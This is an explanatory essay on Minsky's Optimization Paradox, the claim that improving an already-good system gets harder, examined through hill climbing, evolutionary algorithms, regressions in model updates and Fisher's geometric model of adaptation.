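# Why improving an already-good system gets harder: the diminishing returns of local changes in learning machines

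## The claim and what it says

The Optimization Paradox is the claim that when a system improves through small changes, the better it already works, the more likely the next change is to do harm. Marvin Minsky, an American computer scientist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed it in *The Emotion Machine* (2006), a book about how minds work and how engineers might build them. The claim also applies outside computing, since species evolve through mutations and engineers revise designs. A neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers (its weights), learns through many small adjustments to those numbers. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, now edit code, run it and edit it again. If improvement gets harder as any of these gets better, progress should slow even when effort stays the same. That matters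 for the dispute over whether a machine that improves itself would improve faster and faster or level off.

### Why the baby-machines stalled

Minsky came to the claim through an old plan for building intelligent machines. Proudfoot (2017) traces the plan to 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing suggested giving a machine good sense organs and then teaching it to understand and speak English. Turing called such a machine a child machine, and Minsky (2005) calls it a baby-machine in *Part VI. Common Sense*, an online draft of the book's sixth chapter.

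Parts of the chapter take the form of a dialogue. An imaginary programmer proposes a robot that starts with simple "if this, then that" rules and works out more elaborate ones from experience. Minsky replies that several projects had tried this, and that each made progress at first and then stopped extending itself. He guessed that the programs never found good new ways to represent what they knew. He adds that a program which picks up new rules too freely tends to get worse, because it accumulates irrelevant information. An imaginary evolutionist then suggests letting programs mutate and compete, and Minsky answers that most specializations that help in the short term make later change harder. He also expected that very large neural networks would never develop much cleverness. That prediction has turned out to be wrong, since large neural networks now write software and prove theorems.

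Minsky concludes from these cases that statistical, genetic and logical learning schemes had all "tapered off" because they had no way past three obstacles. The first is the Optimization Paradox: the better a system works, "the more likely each change will make it worse". The second is the Investment Principle, that relying on a method that works discourages the search for alternatives. The third is the Parallel Processing Paradox, that changes have more side effects in a system whose parts interact more. This wording comes from the draft, and the labels seem to have changed before publication. *minsky 6* (2008), a blog summary of the chapter, uses the same names for the first two but lists a "Complexity Barrier" in place of the Parallel Processing Paradox.

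The stalled projects are weak evidence that a growing share of changes did harm, because they show only that progress stopped. The same passage contains another possible explanation, the failure to find new representations, which would stall a machine even if its changes were harmless. Minsky gives no counts of changes tried or changes that failed. The paradox is best read as a conjecture, which people can now test on systems where they can log every change.

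### Knobs, scores and hills

Suppose a café has an espresso machine with twenty knobs, which control things such as water temperature, pressure and coarseness of grind. Each knob has ten settings, so there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible versions of the machine, far too many to try. A panel of tasters marks each cup from 0 to 100, and the average mark is the version's *score*. A *local change* is a small alteration to a working system, which here means turning one knob by one notch. If no knob is at the end of its range, the barista can make forty local changes, because each of the twenty knobs can go up or down.

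The *landscape* is a picture of all the versions as ground, with neighbouring versions side by side and each version's score as its height. *Hill climbing* means trying local changes and keeping only those that raise the score. Barto's *Learning as Hillclimbing in Weight Space* gives the standard formal version, which needs only a set of possible versions, a function *f* that assigns each version *x* a score, and a rule *N*(*x*) that lists the versions one simple change away from *x*. The procedure looks in *N*(*x*) for a *y* with *f*(*y*) > *f*(*x*), moves there, and repeats until no such *y* exists. It may take the first improvement it finds or compare all the neighbours and take the best. Either way, it stops at a *local peak*, a version that no single local change can improve, though a far better version may exist elsewhere. When an AI agent does this with program code, editing and testing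 it and keeping each edit only if the score rises, it is running a *keep-or-discard loop*. If the code is the agent's own, the edit is a *self-modification*.

A barista who rolls a die to pick the knob is making a *random change*, one chosen without information about whether it will help. A barista who tastes sourness, remembers that cool water makes coffee sour and raises the temperature is making a *directed change*. Turing made the same distinction in a passage that Minsky quotes at the start of his discussion, saying that survival of the fittest is slow, but an experimenter who can "trace a cause for some weakness" can probably think of a mutation that will fix it. Random changes still lead uphill if something selects among them. Barto describes a bacterium that swims straight, then stops and tumbles before setting off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration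 of an attractive chemical is rising, so its uphill runs last longer than its downhill ones, and it ends up near a peak.

Most neural networks learn by directed changes. The training program calculates the gradient ∇*f*(*x*), the direction in which the score *f* rises most steeply, and moves the weights *x* a little way along it. The new version is *x* + η∇*f*(*x*), where η helps set the length of the step. Even with an accurate gradient, if η is too large, the step overshoots the top of the hill, as Barto notes, and the new version may be worse than the old.

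Minsky wrote "each change" and did not separate random changes from directed ones. The essay *changes to an optimised thing make it worse*, on the discussion site LessWrong, defends a narrower version that covers only unplanned effects. Its example is a traveller on an alien planet who repairs a watch. The traveller fits a new gear to correct the rate, takes out a spring that seems to cause a daily wobble, and sands a lopsided disk into a circle. But the spring had compensated for the original gear swelling and shrinking with the day's heat, and the lopsided disk had allowed for the planet's elliptical orbit. On this view, a directed change has a planned part, which the designer's knowledge steers, and an unplanned part, which is random. Whether the change helps depends on which part is larger. So the paradox can apply to directed changes too, though less strongly the more the designer understands.

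All of this presupposes a fixed score, since "better" and "worse" have a definite meaning only while the score stays the same. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) objects that no change is strictly an improvement, since every gain in one area brings a loss in another, and asks how one would rank a program that is better at chess against one that is better at poker. "No change" is surely too strong (deleting a line that crashes the program loses nothing), but the ranking problem is real. If the café starts marking its coffee on price as well as taste, small changes may improve a recipe that they could not improve before.

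### Three claims that sound like one

Minsky follows the paradox with a restatement: as a system improves, it may become "increasingly harder to find more ways to improve itself". This is about the difficulty of finding changes that help, whereas the paradox is about the share of changes that do harm. Because many changes do neither, the harmful share can rise without improvements becoming harder to find. For example, 10 of the 40 local changes to the untuned espresso machine might improve the coffee, 20 make no difference and 10 spoil it, while on a better-tuned machine the figures might be 10, 5 and 25. The harmful share rises from 25% to 62.5%, as the paradox describes, but improvements are as easy to find as before.

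How much the extra harm matters depends on whether the system can test a change before adopting it. Let every good change add one point and every bad one take a point away. A café that adopts random changes untested breaks even on the untuned machine and loses an average of 0.375 points per change on the tuned one. A hill climber throws the bad changes away and loses only the time it spent on them. For a system of that kind, the question of whether improvement gets harder comes down to three separate claims:

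- The *success rate* falls. This is the share of tried changes that improve the score.
- The *gain per success* shrinks. This is how much the score rises when a change does improve it.
- Progress per unit of effort falls, where effort covers every try, including the failures.

If *p* is the success rate, *g* the average gain per success and *c* the average time per try in hours, a hill climber's expected progress per hour is *p* × *g* / *c*. Each of the three claims is about a different one of these quantities, so any one claim can hold while the other two fail. The table compares an early stage of tuning with three invented later stages.

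| Stage | Success rate | Gain per success | Hours per try | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 1 point | 1 | 0.20 |
| Later, only the success rate has fallen | 10% | 2 points | 1 | 0.20 |
| Later, only the gain per success has shrunk | 20% | 0.5 points | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Later, only progress per hour has fallen | 20% | 1 point | 4 | 0.05 |

Writers on machine intelligence often mean only one of these. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) argues that a machine could improve itself forever without passing a fixed ceiling. If the first generation adds ½ to a starting intelligence of 1, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before, the machine's intelligence never exceeds double its starting level, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … approaches 2. Every generation in this example succeeds, so the success rate stays at 100% while the gains shrink. Shrinking gains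 produce a ceiling only if they shrink fast enough, as they do when they halve each time. If the gains are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total passes 2 at the third generation and eventually exceeds any number, though it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach 10.

The same paper cites Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, on the "complexity brake", his term for the idea that the deeper researchers go into a natural system such as the mind, the more specialized knowledge each further step requires. His claim is about progress per unit of effort. For a whole field, the usual term is *returns to research*, meaning how much further progress a given increase in research effort produces as the field advances. Returns can fall even when the success rate stays the same, because each attempt can take more effort.

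### What would count as evidence

By definition, no local change improves a version at a local peak, so the success rate there is zero, and no change can harm the worst version. Between these extremes, the definitions don't determine the success rate, which need not fall steadily and can even start low. Barto imagines hill climbing over lists of cooking instructions, beginning with a random list. Hardly any random list yields something edible, and a small change to a useless recipe almost always gives another useless recipe. A system may therefore have to become fairly good before its success rate is high enough to fall, so the paradox makes most sense as a claim about systems that already work.

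To test for a falling success rate, an experimenter takes several versions of one system with different scores, tries changes of the same kind and size on each, drawn in the same way, and counts how many improve the score. The result supports the claim if the share of changes that help falls as the starting score rises, and counts against it otherwise. The experimenter has to include failed changes, because the success rate can't be calculated from a project history that lists only accepted edits.

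Directed changes are harder to interpret because whoever chooses them may be getting better or worse at choosing. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, described an effect that works against the paradox. A child who moves on from filling pails with sand to asking how to learn better may find ways of learning that lead to still better ways, and so reach "exponential learning growth". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* describes the opposite danger for a machine that edits itself. As the machine grows more complex, it may need exponentially more intelligence to understand its own workings, and it could lose an ability to analyse itself that it had at the start. A measured success rate for directed changes therefore mixes the difficulty of the problem with the skill of the searcher. Random changes remove that skill from the measurement,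 so they are a cleaner test of difficulty but a less direct guide to what a clever machine would achieve.

Shrinking gains are hard to interpret because they depend partly on the scale used to measure them. On a scale that stops at 100, gains must eventually shrink, because a system at 95 cannot gain ten points. A program that goes from 98% to 99% correct gains only one point on that scale but halves its errors. Stretching or squeezing a scale while keeping the versions in the same order changes the size of every gain but not the success rate. Evidence on gains is therefore useful only when the units are meaningful in themselves, such as the hours a job takes or the rate at which an organism multiplies. Gains can also shrink because of the order in which people make changes. *the structure of the pain of change*, another LessWrong essay, observes that people usually make an obvious improvement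 quickly if it has no serious drawback, which leaves the less rewarding ones for later. But a searcher cannot choose the larger gains first without knowing in advance which they are.

Measuring progress per unit of effort requires a record of everything that went in, including failed tries, the resources used in testing, and any growth in the number or skill of the people or programs doing the work. Steady progress would count against the claim if effort stayed constant, but would support it if effort doubled every year. The stalled baby-machines provide only weak evidence about this claim, since nobody reports how hard their builders kept trying.

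Several mechanisms could make one or more of the claims true. A good system has fewer faults left to repair and more working parts to break. A step of fixed size is more likely to overshoot when the best version is close, especially when there are many directions to step in. When parts depend on one another, a change that damages one can also affect others. Hill climbing runs out of improvements at a local peak, and small gains take more testing to distinguish from noise.

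## Fewer faults to fix, more working parts to break

A panel of 100 switches illustrates the simplest mechanism that would make Minsky's paradox true. Each switch is either right or wrong, and the score is the number that are right. A random change flips one switch, with every switch equally likely to be chosen. If *k* switches are wrong, the flip fixes a fault with probability *k*/100 and otherwise breaks a working switch. The success rate is 50% when half the switches are wrong, 10% when ten are wrong and 1% when one is wrong.

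A hill climber flips a switch back whenever the score falls, so it keeps making progress, but it waits longer and longer for each point. With *k* switches wrong, the next fix takes 100/*k* tries on average. If every switch starts wrong, the expected total is

100/100 + 100/99 + 100/98 + … + 100/1 ≈ 519 tries.

The first 50 fixes take about 69 of those tries. The last ten take 293, including 100 for the final switch. Each fix still adds exactly one point. The panel also has no local peak below a perfect score, because flipping any wrong switch raises it.

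Counting faults instead of points makes the slowdown look milder. Going from 100 faults to 50 takes about 69 tries, and going from 50 to 25 takes about 68. Each try removes 1% of the remaining faults on average, so the error rate halves at a steady pace until only a few faults are left.

### The same puzzle in evolutionary algorithms

Evolutionary algorithms are programs that search by random mutation and selection. Researchers who analyse them use the switch panel as a standard problem, which they call OneMax because the score counts the ones in a string of zeros and ones. The arithmetic is the same as for a collector who receives one random coupon at a time and wants all *n* kinds. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives the exact expected wait, *n* × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*n*), which grows roughly as *n* ln *n*, where ln is the natural logarithm. A panel of 200 switches therefore takes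 about 1,176 tries on average, more than twice the 519 for a panel of 100. Starting the panel of 100 from random positions, with about half the switches already right, reduces its average only to about 449, by the formula in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake* (2013).

The simplest evolutionary algorithm for this problem, the (1+1) EA, flips each switch independently with probability 1/*n* and keeps the result unless the score falls. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives its expected time as e*n* ln *n* − 1.89*n* plus smaller terms, where e is about 2.718. For 100 switches, that is roughly 1,070 tries. The algorithm is slower than flipping one switch at a time because more than a third of its tries flip nothing and about a quarter flip several switches at once. Changing the flip probability doesn't help on large panels, since *A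 New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves that 1/*n* is the best choice for them. But a search that combines parts of two versions can beat the (1+1) EA, and *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015) credits Sudholt with the first example.

### When the average change does harm

Most changes to real systems affect more than one part, as when an AI agent's self-modification repairs some tests and breaks others. Suppose a system passes a share *a* of its tests. A change fixes each failing test with probability *f* and breaks each passing test with probability *b*. The failing share is 1 − *a*, so the change adds (1 − *a*)*f* on average and takes away *ab*:

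expected net change = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

Setting this to zero gives the break-even level, *a*\* = *f*/(*f* + *b*). The average change helps a system below that level and harms one above it. With *f* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, the break-even level is 80%. On the switch panel, *f* and *b* are both 1/100, so the break-even level is 50%.

A system that adopts every change untested drifts towards *a*\* and stays near it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula for language models that revise their own answers, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the two probabilities from a single round of revision and used them to predict five rounds, across eight models and eight sets of questions. The predictions closely matched the results, and changing a model's initial accuracy did not change the level at which its accuracy settled. When a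 perfect checker protected every correct answer, so that *b* was zero, accuracy climbed towards 100%.

A hill climber checks only the total score, not each answer, and its progress depends on how much the effects of changes vary around their average. If the effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of −2.5 points and a standard deviation of 3, about 20% of changes still help, because zero lies 0.83 standard deviations above the mean. The helpful changes add 1.7 points on average, so keeping only those yields about 0.34 points per try, whereas keeping every change would lose 2.5. The table uses the same standard deviation at four stages for a system with 100 tests.

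| Tests passing | Fixed per change | Broken per change | Average net change | Changes that help | Points per try if bad changes are discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 2.5 | +7.5 | 99% | 7.5 |
| 80 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 90 | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 | 20% | 0.34 |
| 95 | 1 | 4.75 | −3.75 | 11% | 0.15 |

The hill climber's progress gradually slows, with no sudden drop at 80%, where the average change turns harmful. In a 1994 Santa Fe Institute working paper, Altenberg defined a population's "evolvability" as its ability to produce "variants fitter than any yet existing". That ability depends on the population's best changes, so it can persist even when the average change is very bad.

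### Updates that fix some answers and break others

Researchers can measure fixes and breakages by testing an old model and its replacement on the same questions. A *negative flip* is a question that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied negative flips in programs that label images. Two copies of one network, trained from different random starting weights, both scored 78.3% but disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If gains and losses were equal, retraining alone broke 5.2% of all answers and fixed as many others. Replacing an early network, AlexNet, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still broke 3% of answers. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found negative flips throughout a standard set of language tasks.

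Language models show the same pattern when developers fine-tune them, or train them further on selected examples. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a fine-tuned model that solved 56.6% of a set of olympiad problems, up from 42.5% for its base model. The fine-tuned model failed some problems that the base model had solved, amounting to 9.2% of the set, so it must have solved another 23.3% that the base model had failed. Models also gained and lost correct answers during training. One model solved 76.7% of a set of competition problems at one stage or another, but only 30% at the end.

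Some of these losses are probably noise, because a language model may answer the same question differently on another try. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each version of several models 2,000 questions, ten times each. For one pair, comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions on which the chance of a right answer had really changed, and a quarter of the flips it found were false alarms. Guessing also produces apparent losses, since two programs that answer yes-or-no questions at random would show 25% negative flips. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, corrected for guessing in nearly 30 comparisons of models before and after further training, and found that the remaining losses were mostly low to moderate.

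Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, dealt with noise by asking three successive OpenAI models 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the chance of a correct answer had moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. When they shuffled the labels of the old and new models, this procedure found almost no changes.

| Update | Type of question | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
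|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

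Every row shows losses as well as gains. The last row's drop of 3.9 points shrinks to 0.04 when the scoring tolerates small departures from the required format, so not all of the losses are losses of ability. The percentages are also higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Xu and Wu avoided tests on which the models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

Whether an update helps can depend on the instructions people give the model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models judge how well passages answered search queries. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human judges from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions, but raised it from 39% to 45% under another.

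Companies made these large, directed updates with a lot of information about what might help, and the updates still broke things. A rise in the average score is the gains minus the losses. These updates can't show that the success rate falls as models improve. Showing that would take a long series of comparable updates, including the ones that companies tried and never released.

### Where the assumptions fail

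The break-even formula treats *b* as fixed, but measurements suggest that it varies. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports counts that let us calculate both probabilities. On 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, the open model Qwen2.5 got 1,245 right. Its successor, Qwen3, got 365 of those wrong and about 428 others right. That makes *f* about 0.24 and *b* about 0.29, so the break-even level is 45%, slightly above the old model's score of 41.5%. If *b* were the same everywhere, the update should have badly damaged any skill that Qwen2.5 had nearly mastered. But on school-level arithmetic problems, where Qwen2.5 already got about nine in ten right, the update broke only 2.6% of its correct answers and raised the score by 3.1 points.

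Guessing explains part of the contrast. Each multiple-choice question had ten options, and by the formula that Harmon and colleagues use, luck alone would account for about 110 of the 365 losses. The rest may be because a model gets easy problems right by a wide margin, so a disturbance that would change a less secure answer doesn't affect them. Sheng and Lu found some support for this on multiple-choice questions, where the old model had mostly had low confidence in the answers that flipped. The link was weaker in mathematics and close to absent in one of their two programming tests. The break-even formula can therefore give much too low a level for a system whose working parts are secure if *b* comes from a less secure system.

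Developers can also lower *b* on purpose. Yan and colleagues added a training penalty for departing from the old model on images the old model had labelled correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of all images, while the error rate rose by only about 0.2 points. The same proportional cut would raise the break-even level in the example above from 80% to 92%. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes a similar method for language models. It removed 40% of negative flips in the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but only 1 to 5% in updates where the new model was far better than the old.

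Differences in how hard faults are to repair, by contrast, lower the pass rate at which the system stalls. The formula gives every failing test the same chance of repair, but *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports that independent training runs from one base model tend to fix the same problems. Some faults are evidently easier to repair than others, and the hard ones remain. Suppose half the tests have a repair chance of 0.35 and half 0.05, so the average is still 0.2. With *b* at 0.05, the easy half settles at 87.5% passing and the hard half at 50%, so the whole system stalls at 69% instead of 80%.

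The assumption that tests break and recover independently matters most to a hill climber. With 100 independent tests, of which 90 pass, about one change in ten improves the score in the running example. With 1,000 independent tests, of which 900 pass, fewer than one in a thousand does. The average change still loses 2.5 points, but chance fixes and breakages even out over so many tests that hardly any change lands far from that. A hill climber on a large system therefore relies on changes that fix many things at once. Its task is harder when repairing one thing damages another. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) documents this in language models trained on problems with checkable answers. Learning to solve some problems made the models less likely to produce correct solutions to others. Average accuracy rose, but the models solved fewer of the problems when given 256 attempts at each.

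These calculations also assume that whoever makes the change doesn't know where the faults are. On the switch panel, keeping a record of which switches have been tested is enough to remove the slowdown. A hill climber with that record never needs more than 100 tries, and if half the switches start out wrong, its expected success rate stays at 50% to the end. Engineers usually have better information than that, because a failing test points to something that needs repair.

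Targeting a known fault can keep the chance of fixing it from falling as the system improves, but the change may still break parts that already work. Suppose an engineer's change repairs its target 60% of the time, however good the system already is, and has an independent 0.5% chance of breaking each passing test. With 100 passing tests, the change has about a 36% chance of repairing its target without breaking anything. With 1,000, the chance is about 0.4%.

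## Distance from the best version, size of the step and number of dimensions

Many parts of a working system can be nearly right, unlike a switch, which is either right or wrong. The temperature knob on the espresso machine might be half a degree out, and a weight in a neural network might be slightly too large. In such a system, the chance that a random change helps depends on how far the system is from its best version, how big the change is, and how many parts can vary independently. In 1930, Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, worked out how these three factors combine while thinking about mutations. According to *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014), Fisher's description took up no more than a page, and biologists seldom used it until the 1990s.

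### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher treated an organism as a point in a space of *n* dimensions, one for each independent trait. The same model applies to a machine with *n* settings that vary continuously. The best version is a point O, the current version lies at distance *d* from it, and the score depends only on that distance, so the landscape is a single round hill. A random change moves the current version a distance *r* in a random direction.

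Let θ be the angle between the step and the straight route to O. By the law of cosines,

new distance² = *d*² − 2*dr* cos θ + *r*²

The change helps if this is less than *d*², which means that

cos θ > *r*/2*d*

Here cos θ is the share of the step that goes towards the best version. *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) states that a step improves the system only if this share exceeds the length of the step divided by twice the distance to the best version. A step at right angles to the direction of the best version (cos θ = 0) always does harm, because it ends outside the sphere of equally good versions that passes through the starting point.

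In three dimensions, the step ends at a random point on a sphere of radius *r* around the current version. If you cut a sphere into slices of equal thickness, each slice has the same area of outer surface, so every value of cos θ between −1 and 1 is equally likely. That gives Fisher's three-dimensional result:

success rate = ½(1 − *r*/2*d*)

(Fisher used *d* for the diameter of the sphere of equally good versions, so his formula has *r*/*d* where this one has *r*/2*d*.) The success rate is close to one half for tiny steps and falls in a straight line to zero at *r* = 2*d*. A step that long can't help even if it points directly at O, because it ends just as far away on the other side.

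With more dimensions, most random directions are nearly at right angles to the route. One way to pick a random direction is to draw *n* independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each dimension, and treat them as the coordinates of an arrow. The part of the arrow that points towards O is then a single standard normal number, *z*. The arrow's squared length averages *n*, with a standard deviation of √(2*n*), as Arnold (2007), in *Foundations of Real-Valued Evolutionary Algorithms*, explains. For large *n* the length is therefore close to √*n*, and cos θ is close to *z*/√*n*. The change helps if *z* is greater than *r*√*n*/2*d*, so

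success rate ≈ 1 − Φ(*r*√*n*/2*d*)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal number is less than *x*. In simulations reported in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), the normal approximation was already very good at ten dimensions.

For a system with 100 dimensions and steps of length 0.1, the table shows what happens as the system approaches the best version. A gain here means a reduction in distance from that version.

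| Distance *d* | *r*√*n*/2*d* | Success rate | Average gain per success | Average progress per 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 0.0064 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% | 0.0053 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2% | 0.0037 | 0.0085 |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.003% | 0.002 | 0.000007 |

The same changes are tried from each starting point. An improvement takes about three tries at *d* = 1 and more than 30,000 at *d* = 0.125. (The approximation is rough at the smaller distance, and the exact success rate in the last row is nearer 0.002%.) The gain per success also shrinks, but only to about a third of its original size, so nearly all the slowdown comes from the falling success rate. This is the pattern Minsky's paradox describes, and it can arise without interaction between parts or local peaks.

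Adding dimensions lowers the success rate, as moving closer to the best version does. At *d* = 1, raising *n* from 100 to 10,000 cuts it from 31% to about three in ten million. This comparison keeps the step's total length the same, so the step moves less along each dimension as *n* grows. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) considers the case where each mutation shifts every trait by a typical amount σ, however many traits there are. The total length is then σ√*n*, and the number inside Φ becomes σ*n*/2*d*, which grows in proportion to *n* instead of √*n*. With σ = 0.01 and *d* = 1, going from 100 traits to 400 lowers the success rate from 31% to 2%, whereas a step whose total length stayed at 0.1 would still succeed 16% of the time.

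Random changes can work well when there are few dimensions. Arnold describes a 1997 experiment by Herdy in which coffee experts tried to match a target taste. In each round, they tasted five randomly altered blends and picked the best. After 11 rounds, they couldn't tell the blend from the target, though its composition was very different from what they would have chosen. Most commercial blends contain at most ten kinds of coffee, so there are at most nine proportions to get right.

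### Smaller steps succeed more often and gain less

A system can bring a falling success rate back towards one half by taking smaller steps. A small enough patch of a smooth hillside is almost a tilted plane, on which half of all directions lead up. But with such small steps, each success gains almost nothing. In the next table, the system stays at *d* = 1 in 100 dimensions and only the step length changes.

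| Step length *r* | Success rate | Average gain per success | Average progress per 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.00008 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 48% | 0.0008 | 0.037 |
| 0.12 | 27% | 0.0074 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.013 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 0.016 | 0.010 |

The steps in the first row succeed most often but make almost no progress. Progress is fastest at a step length of about 0.12, where nearly three-quarters of the tries fail. A high success rate can therefore result from making small changes, so a fair test needs changes of the same size.

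Fisher concluded from the model that organisms adapt through very small mutations. The geneticist Motoo Kimura later corrected this by pointing out that helpful mutations often disappear. Each begins in a single individual, which may leave no offspring for reasons unrelated to the mutation. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. Most tiny improvements are therefore lost, and mutations of intermediate size contribute the most to adaptation.

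H. Allen Orr, an evolutionary biologist, followed whole sequences of mutations from a poorly adapted starting point towards the optimum. As Tenaillon recounts, the sizes of the mutations that spread formed a roughly exponential distribution, with many small ones and a few large ones. The mutation size that gave the fastest progress was large far from the optimum and small near it. A population loses many of its small improvements, so its best step is longer than that of a hill climber that measures the score exactly and keeps every improvement. In Orr's equations, the best value of *r*√*n*/2*d* for a population is slightly above 0.9, which corresponds to a success rate of about 18%. The hill climber does best at 0.61, where its success rate is 27%.

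### The cost of complexity

Orr also found that organisms with more traits adapt more slowly, for three reasons. Helpful mutations are rarer, and because they are also smaller, they are more likely to disappear by chance and add less if they spread. Biologists call this the *cost of complexity*. In the equations in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity*, the speed of adaptation contains a factor of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of traits, and another factor that also falls as *n* rises. Doubling the number of traits therefore more than halves the speed if the mutations stay the same size.

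The effect of the number of dimensions depends on what counts as a dimension. Fisher's model assumes that every mutation affects all the traits, each independently of the others. Real traits often change together, as when a mutation makes all of an animal's bones longer. Martin and Lenormand (2006), in *A General Multivariate Extension of Fisher's Geometrical Model*, showed that many interacting traits behave like a much smaller number of independent ones. They concluded that complexity may slow adaptation, but much less than earlier theory had suggested. Yıldırım and James (2026), in *Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*, compared yeast, fruit flies and mice. They found that the more complex species adapted more slowly, but that the number of traits each gene influences predicted the effects of mutations better than the complexity of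 the whole organism did.

A neural network with a billion weights likewise has at most a billion dimensions in Fisher's sense, and it may behave as if it had far fewer, because changing the weights in some directions hardly affects the score. So we can't work out its success rate by putting the number of weights into the formula. Hwang and colleagues add that calling *n* "complexity" can mislead, since even an organism with a single trait can have a landscape with many peaks once its mutations combine.

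Fisher's model also assumes that the optimum is fixed. If the environment changes, the distance to the optimum, *d*, grows and helpful mutations become common again. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* finds that more complex organisms adapt in larger steps when the optimum moves, but in smaller steps when it is fixed.

### Steps that shorten as the search gets closer

Fisher's formula contains *r* and *d* only as the ratio *r*/*d*, so the success rate never falls if a searcher halves the step length whenever the distance halves. But the searcher usually doesn't know the distance.

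Engineers who design evolutionary algorithms met this problem early. *Evolution Strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) shows a program searching in ten dimensions with random steps of a fixed typical size. It started with each coordinate ten units from its best value, made good progress for a while and then slowed almost to a halt. In 1973, the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg had already derived the success rate of a random step on a round hill, which specialists call the sphere model. His formula is the same as Fisher's in different symbols. He also calculated the step length that gives the fastest progress. It is proportional to the distance from the top, and about 27% of steps of that length succeed.

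The searcher can therefore use the success rate to judge whether the steps are the right length. As *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) explains, a high rate probably means that too much time is going into minor gains, and a low one means that gains of any size take too long to find. Rechenberg's *one-fifth success rule* lengthens the steps if more than a fifth of recent tries succeeded and shortens them if fewer did. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) credits Devroye, and Schumer and Steiglitz, with independently inventing the same kind of method.

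The figure of one fifth is a compromise. Rechenberg had also studied a different landscape, a long corridor that slopes steadily upwards between walls, where the best success rate is 1/(2e), or about 18%. He chose 20% as a target that would suit both landscapes. On the round hill, aiming for 20% instead of 27% slows progress by only about 7%.

Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers (2018), in *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces*, analysed a simple version of the rule. The program multiplies the step length by a number α greater than 1 after each success and divides it by the fourth root of α after each failure. One success and four failures cancel out, so the step length settles where one try in five succeeds. They proved that on the round hill the expected time to reach a given precision is proportional to the number of dimensions multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the starting distance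 to the target distance. This means the distance shrinks by a constant factor over a given number of tries. With the best possible step length in *n* dimensions, each try reduces the distance by 0.202/*n* of its current value on average, so in 100 dimensions it takes about 340 tries to halve the distance, however large or small it is.

The table compares this with a search whose steps stay at 0.1. The last column uses the standard formula for fitness in Tenaillon's review, e<sup>−*d*²/2</sup>, which equals 1 at the optimum.

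| Distance | Tries with step length fixed at 0.1 | Tries with the best step length throughout | Rise in fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.5 | about 360 | about 340 | 0.28 |
| From 0.5 to 0.25 | about 850 | about 340 | 0.09 |
| From 0.25 to 0.125 | more than 100,000 | about 340 | 0.02 |

For the search that adjusts its steps, whether improvement gets harder depends on how we measure it. The success rate stays at 27%, contrary to the claim that helpful changes become rarer. Each 340 tries add about a quarter to a third as much fitness as the 340 before, but the distance to the best version keeps halving at a steady rate. Fitness is the measure that matters to an organism, but halvings may matter more to a telescope maker, because each halving of the error in a mirror may bring a new class of objects into view.

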